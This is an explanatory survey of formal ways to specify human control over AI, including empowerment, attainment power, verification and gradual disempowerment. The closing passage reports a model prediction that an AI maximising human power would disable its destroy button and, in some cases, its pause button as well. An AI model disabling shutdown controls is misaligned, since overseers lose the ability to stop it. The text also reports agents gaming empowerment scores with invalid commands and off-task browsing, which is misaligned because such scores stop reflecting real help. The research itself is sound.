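# Formal specifications of human influence, empowerment and retained oversight

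## What would a checkable statement that humans remain in control have to say?

Formal specifications of human influence are attempts to define mathematically what it would mean for people to keep control of artificial intelligence systems and the world those systems act in. They draw on information theory, reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward), social choice theory and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as required). Researchers have proposed several since the mid-2000s. Some measure how much a person's actions can change what happens next, and others measure how many goals a person could reach. Still others limit the AI system's own power, or require that people can always correct it or switch it off.

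Demands that humans remain in control of AI are common and usually informal. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, and that 22 political leaders have endorsed it. The signatories want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, states more bluntly that "Humanity must remain in control", and adds that people should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide and override AI systems. These statements provide no way to tell whether a given ministry or chatbot complies, though this isn't a serious fault in political texts, which have to gather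 signatures first.

"Meaningful human control", an older requirement from the debate on autonomous weapons, goes further. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on two conditions from the philosophical literature. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it properly, both morally and technically. In response to critics who have called the concept ill-defined, the paper proposes four properties for designers to work towards. One is that a person's responsibility should match their actual ability and authority to control the system. A design team can use this guidance, but a computer could not check whether a system meets the requirement, because the conditions don't specify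 which reasons are relevant or how closely the system's behaviour has to follow them.

### What a verifier needs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, relative to a model of the system and its environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual way to check one. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools attach a certificate to a "yes", which is evidence, such as a proof, that a checker can confirm without repeating the search that produced it.

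*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) arranges the same material in a way that suits AI better. Its scheme has a world model, which mathematically describes states, actions and their consequences; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies the guarantee. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through ad hoc testing and automated attacks, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the tester at least knows how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined.

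Even a level 10 proof holds only relative to the world model. If that model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real-world guarantee for a proof covering n steps falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, it is about 37%.

### A permit office

A small example makes the pieces concrete. A resident presses one of four buttons to get one of four permits, A to D. She wants A on 90% of days. An AI assistant stands between the button and the permit, and it may follow any of these rules:

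- (i) Faithful relay: it issues the permit she asked for.
- (ii) Hidden shift: it issues the next permit along (B for A, C for B, and round to A for D), and she does not know this.
- (iii) Always A: it issues A whatever she presses.
- (iv) Noisy relay: it issues the right permit with probability 0.85 and each of the three wrong ones with probability 0.05.

A stop control removes the assistant and restores direct service. It always works, but the effort of using it is a loss of 0.2 to the resident, on a scale where the right permit is worth 1.

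A state describes everything the model includes at one moment, which here is whether the assistant is still in place and which permit, if any, the resident holds. An action is something an agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation, so each of the four rules above is a policy for the assistant.

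Such a model is called a Markov game when several agents act in it and each has a reward to pursue. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a game with two players, a human and an AI, who share a reward function that only the human knows, so the AI has to attend to the human's feedback to do well. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the states, actions and transitions but replace the rewards with a wide set of possible goals for each person.

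Any claim about the resident's influence also needs an assumption about how she behaves, which nothing so far specifies. Heitzig and Potham assume a rule for how a person would act for each goal they might have, which we can call a human model. How much influence the resident has depends heavily on this model. Under the hidden shift, a resident who presses B whenever she wants B will never get it, while one who has worked out the shift presses A and gets B every time.

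When nobody can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the modeller specify a set of things the person might do, and that the verifier confirm the property for every one of them. This avoids assuming which of them the person will do. But as Seshia and colleagues had already pointed out for self-driving cars in city traffic, a model that allows too many behaviours tends to produce so many spurious failures that the verification becomes useless in practice.

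A country, unlike the permit office, is too large to model completely. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that one system may combine rigorous models of its engineering with weaker models of its dealings with the social world, and human influence belongs mostly in the weaker models. Models learned from data may have a wider scope. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, warns against inferring the safety of such a model from its predictive accuracy alone, since errors in memory, evaluation or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis. This research agenda has some partial results, but it does not describe existing tools for modelling societies.

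### What did happen and what could have

The requirement that the temperature in a tank never exceed 100 degrees is what computer scientists call a safety property. Any violation happens at a definite moment, which a complete log of temperature readings would include. If no reading in the log is above 100 degrees, the tank has complied so far.

The log may not show whether the statement "The resident can get any of the four permits" is true. Suppose she wants A ten days running, which has roughly a one-in-three chance of happening if the days are independent. The log for those days would show button A and permit A on every line under both the faithful relay and the always-A rule. Under the faithful relay, she could have had B on any of those days by asking, but under the always-A rule she could have had it only by using the stop control. The stop control raises the same problem, because a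 year in which nobody used it is equally consistent with a working control and a disconnected one.

Pressing B and checking the output shows only whether that one button works on that day. An assistant that recognised test requests and relayed only those faithfully would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this worry about empirical testing in general, since a system might detect features unique to the test environment and behave differently there.

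This difficulty has an exact version in logic. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) distinguishes linear-time languages, which describe single runs of a system, each with one future, from branching-time languages, which describe a tree in which each moment may lead to different possible futures. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) defines "always possibly P" to mean that any permitted run, stopped at any point, has some permitted continuation in which P eventually becomes true. No formula of linear-time temporal logic expresses this property for systems in general, but Lamport shows how to prove it for a particular system, given its specification.

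So the checker needs the model and all the runs it allows. Model checking, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes, tests a property against every possible execution of the model. Software that monitors a live system has only the current execution, which can be too little to check even simpler properties. For example, no finite observation is enough to decide whether every request eventually gets an answer (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, *Adventures in Monitorability*, 2019).

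Lamport himself sees little use in possibility as a requirement on real systems. In his note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he gives the example of a cash machine. He could get money out of it without having an account if a meteorite hit it. A customer wants a much stronger, conditional guarantee that if she presses the right buttons, she must receive the money.

This seems right, and it rules out the weakest reading of "control". Under the noisy relay every permit is possible whichever button the resident presses, so bare possibility would credit her with control over permits that she gets by accident. A usable statement has to claim that there is something the person can do, and that if she does it the outcome follows, or follows with a stated probability, whatever else the model allows to happen. (Logics of ability exist to express claims of this shape.)

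A conditional statement can also be trivially true. "Whenever the resident presses stop, the assistant withdraws" holds in an office where she can never reach the control. Hillel Wayne, a consultant in formal methods, describes this problem in Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026). A checker can confirm that any worker in the "Retry" state eventually leaves it simply because no worker can enter that state. One therefore also has to prove that the condition can occur. Wayne's favourite example of a possibility that matters in itself is a man who cannot shut down his computer because another program keeps interrupting the shutdown. He adds that Alloy and TLA+, the two main tools he works with, have no native support for properties about what is possible.

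Lamport agrees that possibility proofs are worth having, but only as sanity checks. If nobody can press the button in the model, he takes the model to be wrong. But if an AI system might block the button, the model could instead be an accurate description of a bad office.

### Four choices

A specification of human control has to define whose influence it protects, over what, against which AI behaviour, and compared with which baseline. Two specifications can both be called "human control" and differ on all four.

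A checkable statement would have to specify whose influence it covers. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. By that definition, humanity is still in charge if a single human dictator makes all those decisions, so a specification about humanity as a whole can hold while almost everyone has lost their say. Heitzig and Potham instead start with the power of individuals and combine it in a way that favours those who have least.

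The statement must also specify what people have influence over. Bales distinguishes power over other people, the power to do things (in particular, the capacity to build a flourishing life), and influence over the course of civilisation. In the permit office, the resident might have complete influence over whether she has a permit by the end of the day but none over the rules for issuing permits.

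The statement must also specify which AI behaviour it assumes. Suppose the assistant relays faithfully today but could change to the hidden shift tomorrow. The resident has lost nothing under its present policy, but if it could adopt any policy, she can count only on the stop control. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's power with the AI's policy as given. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit for the opposite view, that whoever could control you has power over you even if they never use it, although Bales's own argument concentrates on power that somebody actually exercises. Requiring a specification to hold for every possible policy is safer but far more demanding, and a system with many capabilities may be unable to meet that requirement at all.

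Finally, the statement has to specify the baseline against which a loss of influence is measured. The noisy relay reduces the resident's influence compared with direct service, but increases it compared with an earlier assistant that made more mistakes. Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for moving the world away from a baseline, cannot be computed until someone chooses one. The riskiest choice is a moving baseline, because a rule that allows people to lose 2% of their influence each year, measured against the previous year, lets them lose half of it in about 35 years without any violation.

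### Gradual disempowerment

Slow loss of that kind is the main reason for wanting specifications that reach beyond a single machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought. Any system that neglected basic human needs therefore eventually collapsed. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. As AI takes over the work, the dependence shrinks, and people's ability to steer these systems weakens too. A state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did.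 Losses in one system also spread to others, since economic power can buy political influence. The process could end with people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, without anyone having seized control.

The argument makes a forecast from incentives, and a critic could reject any of several steps. But it describes a failure that a specification should be able to catch and that most specifications are poorly suited to catch. The failure doesn't require any individual assistant to misbehave, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. The argument also weakens part of the case for verification. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first two, that a model can include its own uncertainty and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions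 about the world, still hold. The third is that an AI dangerous enough to take over must be able to plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a gradual loss of influence need not involve such an AI, so in that case the third reply gives no reason to expect that a society can be modelled accurately enough.

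## How much can a person's actions change what happens?

The permit office, at least, is small enough to model completely, so one can calculate how much influence the resident has there. One approach is to measure how much the outcome depends on which button she presses. She has no influence if she gets the same permit whatever she does, and a good deal if each button reliably leads to a different permit. Information theory provides a unit for measuring the cases in between.

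Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed this measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They were studying animals and artificial agents, not human control of AI. They wanted one quantity that could replace the many specific things organisms seek, such as sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee or money for a person. They suggested that all of these give their owner more options. Counting the available actions would be too crude, since several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times.

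### Influence in bits

The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice between four equally likely permits has 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which permit it is. In general H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value x. The mutual information between an action A and the next state S′ is then

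I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the next state before learning what the agent did, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference measures how much the observer learns about the next state from knowing the action.

Mutual information depends on the agent's habits as well as on the environment. If the resident pressed A every day, her presses would carry no information even through a perfect relay, because nobody was ever in doubt about the permit. Klyubin and colleagues therefore use channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce. Engineers use the same quantity for the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Empowerment in state s is

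E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where p(a) gives the probability of each action. The resident never has to press the buttons in the pattern that achieves the maximum. The formula describes what she could do to the outcome.

In Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, S′ is what the agent's sensors register, so influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. For example, if you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the effect, you have no control over it under this definition, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it firing. Many later papers define S′ as the state of the world instead.

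The four rules in the permit office are easy to score if we leave the stop control aside for now. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. The faithful relay gives the resident log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The hidden shift also gives her 2 bits, because each button still produces a different permit. The always-A rule gives her 0. Under the noisy relay, her best pattern is to press all four buttons equally often, which makes H(S′) 2 bits. Knowing which button she pressed leaves about 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the result (the match with the 85% success rate is a coincidence), so her empowerment is about 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits.

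### Longer horizons and useless buttons

Many actions matter only after several steps. To calculate n-step empowerment, researchers treat each sequence of n actions as a single action and measure how much information it can carry into the state n steps later. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst squares, from which it can reach about 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach about 46. In most of this work, the agent commits to the whole sequence in advance. Letting it react along the way can increase its empowerment.

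The simpler method of assuming that every action is equally likely, without the maximisation, can understate an agent's influence, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state. If it picks uniformly, it nearly always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is 1 bit, which is correct because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

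The error grows with longer horizons. In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent starts in a state where its two actions have different results, but many longer sequences of actions end in a trap it can't leave. When actions are weighted uniformly, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, although the agent can still bring about either of two outcomes. Measured by capacity, it stays at 2. This difference matters for any measure of human control, because a person with one working button among a hundred still has a choice if they know which one works.

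### Computing it

When results are uncertain, researchers usually find the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which needs the probability of every next state for every action. It works as follows:

1. Start with all actions equally likely.
2. For each action a, calculate how far its results differ from the average results under the current probabilities: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) ln [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], summing over the next states s′.
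3. Multiply the probability of each action by e to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat until the average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, stops changing. That average is the capacity (divide by ln 2 to get bits).

In the example with 100 actions, the odd one out starts with d = ln 100, so step 3 multiplies its weight by 100, while the other weights hardly change. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest, which is the correct answer after a single round. Noisy problems take more rounds, but each round is simple.

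The difficulty is the size of the table. With four buttons there are about a million possible sequences over ten days and about 10¹⁸ over thirty. In the version that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Each independent yes-or-no fact in the model also doubles the number of states, so a hundred such facts produce more than 10³⁰ states. Salge and colleagues describe one way to reduce the computation, which is to keep only the sequences that contribute most and extend those further. The result is an approximation, as is almost every empowerment figure for a system of realistic size.

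### Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

An AI system can also take a person's empowerment as its objective. Heitzig and Potham cite Salge and Polani (2017) as an example that uses channel capacity. Du and colleagues (2020) introduced AvE ("assistance via empowerment"), which estimates the person's empowerment from randomly simulated actions. Myers and colleagues (2024) instead used "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, because a neural network can learn to estimate it from examples. Both groups mostly worked with grid worlds and simple video games, according to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025).

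Dropping the maximum makes the quantity easier to estimate but changes what it means. Suppose the resident wants A on 90% of days and the other permits equally often on the rest. Under the faithful relay, her effective empowerment is about 0.63 bits, although her capacity is 2 bits. If she always wanted A, her effective empowerment would fall to zero, so an assistant rewarded for this quantity would do better with a fickle user than with one who knows what she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls maximising information of this kind and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because maximising the information requires randomness that pursuing a goal avoids.

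Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write computer programs. The assistant suggests some text, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then writes a little more. The information that the programmer's next piece of text carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the entropy of that piece, so predictable text carries little influence. The method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that is sufficiently likely according to a language model and then stop, which is meant to leave the real decisions to the programmer. The bound implies that programmers give up little influence by letting the assistant write the predictable part, but it doesn't guarantee that their next choice will make much difference, even if entropy is high at the stopping point.

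The training data consisted of 4,138 programming questions, each with one attempted solution. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the solutions, so they involved no human choices. Gemma also simulated the programmer in a test on 554 problems. Gemma's success rate with Empower was on average 192% higher than with an assistant fine-tuned on the same solutions without the stopping rule.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who used Empower and an untrained model for 15 minutes each. The untrained model's suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most participants (78%) preferred Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. They also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference wasn't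 statistically significant.

These results support the modest claim that people like an assistant that stops before it starts guessing. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were roughly half as long, so some of the preference may be for fewer interruptions. The simulations provide some evidence against that explanation. Capping an untrained model at ten tokens brought its acceptance rate close to Empower's for two of the three assistant models, but the capped model produced fewer correct programs than Empower did. None of these figures measures the programmers' empowerment.

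In the simulations, Empower continued a suggestion only while the likelihood of the whole continuation stayed above about 80%. The resident in the permit office example asks for A on 90% of days, so an assistant trained this way would learn to fill in A for her. In the coding set-up she could reject the suggestion, but without that right she would be living under a rule very close to the always-A rule.

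In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) applied the measure to AI agents themselves. Their method, EELMA, uses neural networks to estimate, from text alone, how much an agent's action reveals about the state a random number of steps later. They first tested it on a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

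Song and colleagues then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. Empowerment correlated strongly with task success in three of the four domains (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) but not at all in the fourth, a shopping site where the hard part was reasoning about prices. The correlation across all domains was 0.39, though measures that reward visiting many different states did worse. The models are now well behind the best, so the study is more useful as a test of the estimator than as a description of current agents.

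Estimated empowerment was also higher when an agent gained access to more than it had before. In one experiment, the agent had to find a hidden username and password. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative score to their approximation, whose bias need not vanish with limited data. Such an estimate can be useful for monitoring, but it isn't a lower bound on a person's influence, so nobody could use it to certify that the person's empowerment stays above a required minimum.

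### Could it specify human control?

Suppose a regulator required that the resident's empowerment over her permit never fall below 1 bit. The always-A rule would fail and the faithful relay would pass, as they should. The noisy relay would pass too, which is defensible. But the hidden shift would also pass, even though a resident who trusts the labels would never get the permit she asks for.

A person's empowerment does not depend on whether she understands her options. If an AI system handed her a remote control for the entire universe with unlabelled buttons, her empowerment would be enormous, but she would have very little control over anything. This is because empowerment is calculated for the best pattern of actions, as if whoever chose it knew exactly what each action did. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for the information that events reveal about a person's goal.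 Swapping which goal leads to which outcome leaves this information unchanged, but can reduce her chance of attaining any of those goals to zero.

Salge and colleagues provide a partial remedy by distinguishing the empowerment of an agent that knows the state of the world from that of an agent that doesn't. For the second, they average the results of each action over all the states the world might be in before calculating the capacity. Suppose the office might be shifting permits by zero, one, two or three places, each equally likely, and the resident can't tell which. Every button then has a one in four chance of giving her any particular permit, so her empowerment is zero. This seems right for the unlabelled remote control, at least until she starts experimenting with it.

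It doesn't help with the hidden shift, however, because there the rule is fixed, so nothing needs averaging, and the resident is wrong about the rule. To catch this case, a verifier would need to know what she believes, which requires the kind of human model that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

The result also depends on how far ahead one looks and which states one distinguishes. The calculation so far has left out the stop control. When it is included, the resident makes two moves. She first presses stop or leaves it alone, then presses one of the four buttons. The table assumes that direct service is error-free.

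| Rule | One move, counting only permits | Two moves, counting only permits | Two moves, also counting whether the assistant is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful relay | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Hidden shift | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Always A | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Noisy relay | 1.15 bits | 2 bits | 2.64 bits |

With two moves and only permits counted, all four offices score the same. The always-A rule no longer shows up as a problem because the resident can escape from it, and the formula doesn't count the effort this takes. Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the horizon is long enough for an agent to reach every square of a maze from every other, so all squares score the same, whether they are good positions or bad ones. A short horizon, on the other hand, leaves out whatever lies just beyond it.

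The third column scores higher than the second only because the model now distinguishes more states. An office could exploit this by always issuing permit A but printing on the receipt which button the resident pressed. If the state includes the receipt, she has 2 bits of empowerment and still can't get permit B. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this consequence from the start. In their example, an agent that can produce a flash of light in the dark, and see it, gains empowerment whether or not the flash is "useful".

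That was harmless in a theory of how senses evolve, but it is a serious flaw in an assistant's objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising capacity can give a person a board of irrelevant switches instead of helping with any goal she might have. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect that nobody had designed. One model scored well on empowerment but badly on its tasks because 40% of its attempts at Reddit tasks went to websites outside the test. In a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher on empowerment by inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

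Those who favour empowerment can reply that the measure is attractive because it ignores goals. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes without having a particular bottle in mind. An assistant that tries to infer what someone wants may get it wrong. Ellis and colleagues add that rewards may represent human values badly, that values can change, and that optimising for them can lead to manipulation. Even *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which is mainly about the harm that empowerment-based assistants can do to bystanders, calls the appeal of helping people without inferring their goals "intuitive". An auditor also needn't find out what the resident wants or predict how she will behave, because capacity depends only on the transition probabilities.

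This is a real advantage, but a limited one, because someone still has to decide which differences between states count. Counting permits while ignoring receipts is a judgement about what matters to the resident. The main theoretical argument for empowerment as a guide to usefulness involves a similar assumption. Song and colleagues adopt Myers and colleagues' proof that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on an agent's average reward, but the proof holds only when rewards are spread uniformly over the states. People's goals aren't spread that way, since most residents care a great deal about the permit and not at all about the receipt.

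Low empowerment values are more informative than high ones. If the states record what matters to the resident, very low empowerment means that she can't reliably choose between outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues express this limit as a series of inequalities between empowerment and the attainment of goals. A regulator could reasonably use a minimum level of empowerment to reject the always-A rule, but would need another criterion to reject the hidden shift.

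## Can people attain the goals they might have?

The hidden shift passes an empowerment test because the resident's presses still decide which permit comes out. To catch it, a specification has to measure whether she gets the permit she was trying to get. Heitzig and Potham built a measure for this purpose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and rebuilt it on axioms in 2026. For every goal a person might have, they calculate how likely she would be to reach it if she tried, then combine these probabilities into one number, measured in bits. They call this number individual power, though "attainment power" is a more descriptive name.

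The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, not only by their income or satisfaction. Sen's best-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both eat equally little, but the person who is fasting could eat. Applying the approach usually requires a list of the capabilities that matter most. Heitzig and Potham avoid making one because they think such lists are hard to compile and would require an AI system to understand a great deal about human life. Instead, they count any condition of the world that a person might want to bring about.

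Their AI therefore neither knows nor guesses what the resident actually wants. It needs only a world model and a human model.

### From goals to bits

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the resident holds permit B. Her capability C for that goal depends on the current state s:

- If the goal already holds in s, C(s) = 1.
- If s is an end state and the goal doesn't hold, C(s) = 0.
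- Otherwise C(s) = γ × the average of C(s′) over the possible next states s′.

The average assumes that she acts as the human model predicts for someone pursuing this goal, that the AI follows its actual policy, and that other people pursue goals drawn at random. One can calculate C by working backwards from the end states. C is the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for each step of delay by the discount γ, a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.97.

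Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms about capability. It must depend only on how likely different courses of events are, it must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and it must be 1 only when the goal already holds. It must also depend only on the next step's capabilities and rise when they rise, and comparisons between two situations must ignore whatever the situations have in common. These axioms narrow the options, but the discounted probability is not the only formula that satisfies them. Heitzig and Potham chose it because it is the simplest one that does, and they acknowledge that the choice is pragmatic.

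Attainment power then combines the capabilities for all possible goals g:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) and the logarithm follow from seven more axioms. Under the first four, goals count equally whatever their labels, power rises with every capability, a goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. The only measures that satisfy all four add up some function of each capability. Requiring that rankings stay the same when every goal is discounted equally means that function has to be C raised to the exponent ζ. The logarithm comes from requiring the power in two unconnected activities to add up.

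The remaining axiom, on reliability, requires ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose one office can give the resident either of two permits with certainty, while another offers four permits but succeeds only half the time. With ζ = 1 both sums are 2, so the offices tie. With ζ = 2 the sums are 2 and 4 × ¼ = 1, or 1 bit for the reliable office and 0 bits for the other. The reliable office scores higher whenever ζ is above 1 and lower whenever it is below 1.

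Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the power scores for free choice and pure chance symmetric around 0. When she can choose freely among the four permits, her power is 2 bits. If the office instead hands out one of the four at random whatever she presses, each capability is ¼ and her power is −2 bits, which they interpret as chance having all the power. When the outcome is fixed in advance, neither she nor chance has any power, and the score is 0.

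The reliability axiom has the awkward consequence that an assistant can gain by neglecting the requests that are hardest to fulfil. For example, an office that succeeds 70% of the time with each of four permits gives the resident 0.97 bits of power. If it raises two of the success rates to 100% and lets the other two fall to 40%, the average stays the same but her power rises to 1.21 bits.

### The permit office again

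The table applies the formula to the permit office with ζ = 2. It leaves out the stop control and the discount for a single step. In every row except the third, it assumes that the resident presses the button labelled with the permit she wants.

| Rule | Empowerment | Attainment power, four permits as goals | Attainment power, "no permit yet" also a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful relay | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
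| Hidden shift, she trusts the labels | 2 bits | −∞ | 0 bits |
| Hidden shift, she has worked it out | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Always A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Noisy relay | 1.15 bits | 1.53 bits | 1.96 bits |

Attainment power detects the hidden shift, which empowerment could not. If she trusts the labels, every capability is zero, so her attainment power, which is a logarithm, is minus infinity. This result comes entirely from the human model, because the office is the same in the third row.

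The last column follows the 2026 paper's rule that every state must belong to some goal. At least one goal therefore always holds at the start, so the sum can't fall below 1 and the score can't fall below 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead assume that no goal holds at the start, and they allow a score of minus infinity.

The rule prevents infinite scores, but it gives the resident of the always-A office 1 bit of power although nothing she does makes any difference. The formula counts both having no permit now and having permit A later as goals she can attain. Similarly, a passenger locked in a train that stops at eight stations would have 2.9 bits with γ = 0.99 if being at each station were a possible goal. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham had suggested choosing the goals so that every course of events fulfils exactly one of them, which gives the passenger 0 bits. An auditor using the measure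 should insist on a similar choice of goals.

Once the stop control is added, the human model can reflect the loss of 0.2 that the resident suffers when she uses it, although the formula has no term for that loss. If the effort puts her off half the time, then under the always-A rule she stops the assistant on only half the occasions when she wants B, C or D, and her power is log₂(1 + 3 × ¼), or about 0.81 bits. Two-move empowerment was 2 bits whether or not she was willing to use the control.

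Heitzig and Potham prove that attainment power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice where each outcome is a goal, ζ = 1, and the person never makes mistakes. The inequality fails once the human model includes errors, because errors reduce attainment power but don't change empowerment.

### How an AI that maximised it would behave

Heitzig and Potham propose the measure as an objective for AI systems as well as a way of scoring them. Their AI maximises it "softly", meaning that the AI is more likely to take an action the more long-term human power it leads to, but doesn't always take the action with the highest score. They chose this approach because the world model may be wrong and the formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power. They prove some of their predictions about the AI's behaviour for very small models and offer others as hypotheses, without formal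 analysis.

Heitzig and Potham's model predicts that the AI would limit the number of options it offers, whereas an assistant maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible. In the model, people make more mistakes with longer menus, and the best menu length is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. Someone with β = 3 picks the right option from a menu of four about 87% of the time. With ζ = 2, the best menu for her has 19 options, from which she would pick the right one only 53% of the time. At this ζ, her success rate with the best menu falls towards one half as she chooses more reliably, so the limit on options is weaker than it sounds. Raising ζ to 5 cuts her menu to about five options.

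The AI would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The AI can commit to acting only after k identical orders in a row, starting again whenever two orders conflict. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability is 0.891 for a single order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three, so the AI would wait for two. The 2025 paper gave three because its formula didn't discount the final, successful round. An assistant maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask, because the formula for empowerment doesn't include mistakes.

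Binding commitments would be attractive for a related reason. In an example from 2025, Heitzig and Potham let the AI perform a task itself, offer the person two labelled buttons, or offer her two working buttons without labels. With ζ = 2, she has 0 bits if the AI performs the task, up to 1 bit with the labelled buttons, and −1 bit with the unlabelled ones, because she has to guess. The 2026 paper proves more generally that if a person is perfectly rational and treats as possible anything the AI has not ruled out, the AI does best to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. An assistant of this kind would have no reason to hide the shift in the permit office. The proof assumes that the AI can announce its whole policy, which Heitzig and Potham say will generally be impossible for a complicated policy.

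The predictions about shutdown are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases it enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because destruction, unlike a pause, would permanently deprive the person of its help. In one simulation, the person's power scores 100 with the AI running and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. If it expects her to press it more often, or considers itself more useful than these scores imply, it disables both buttons.

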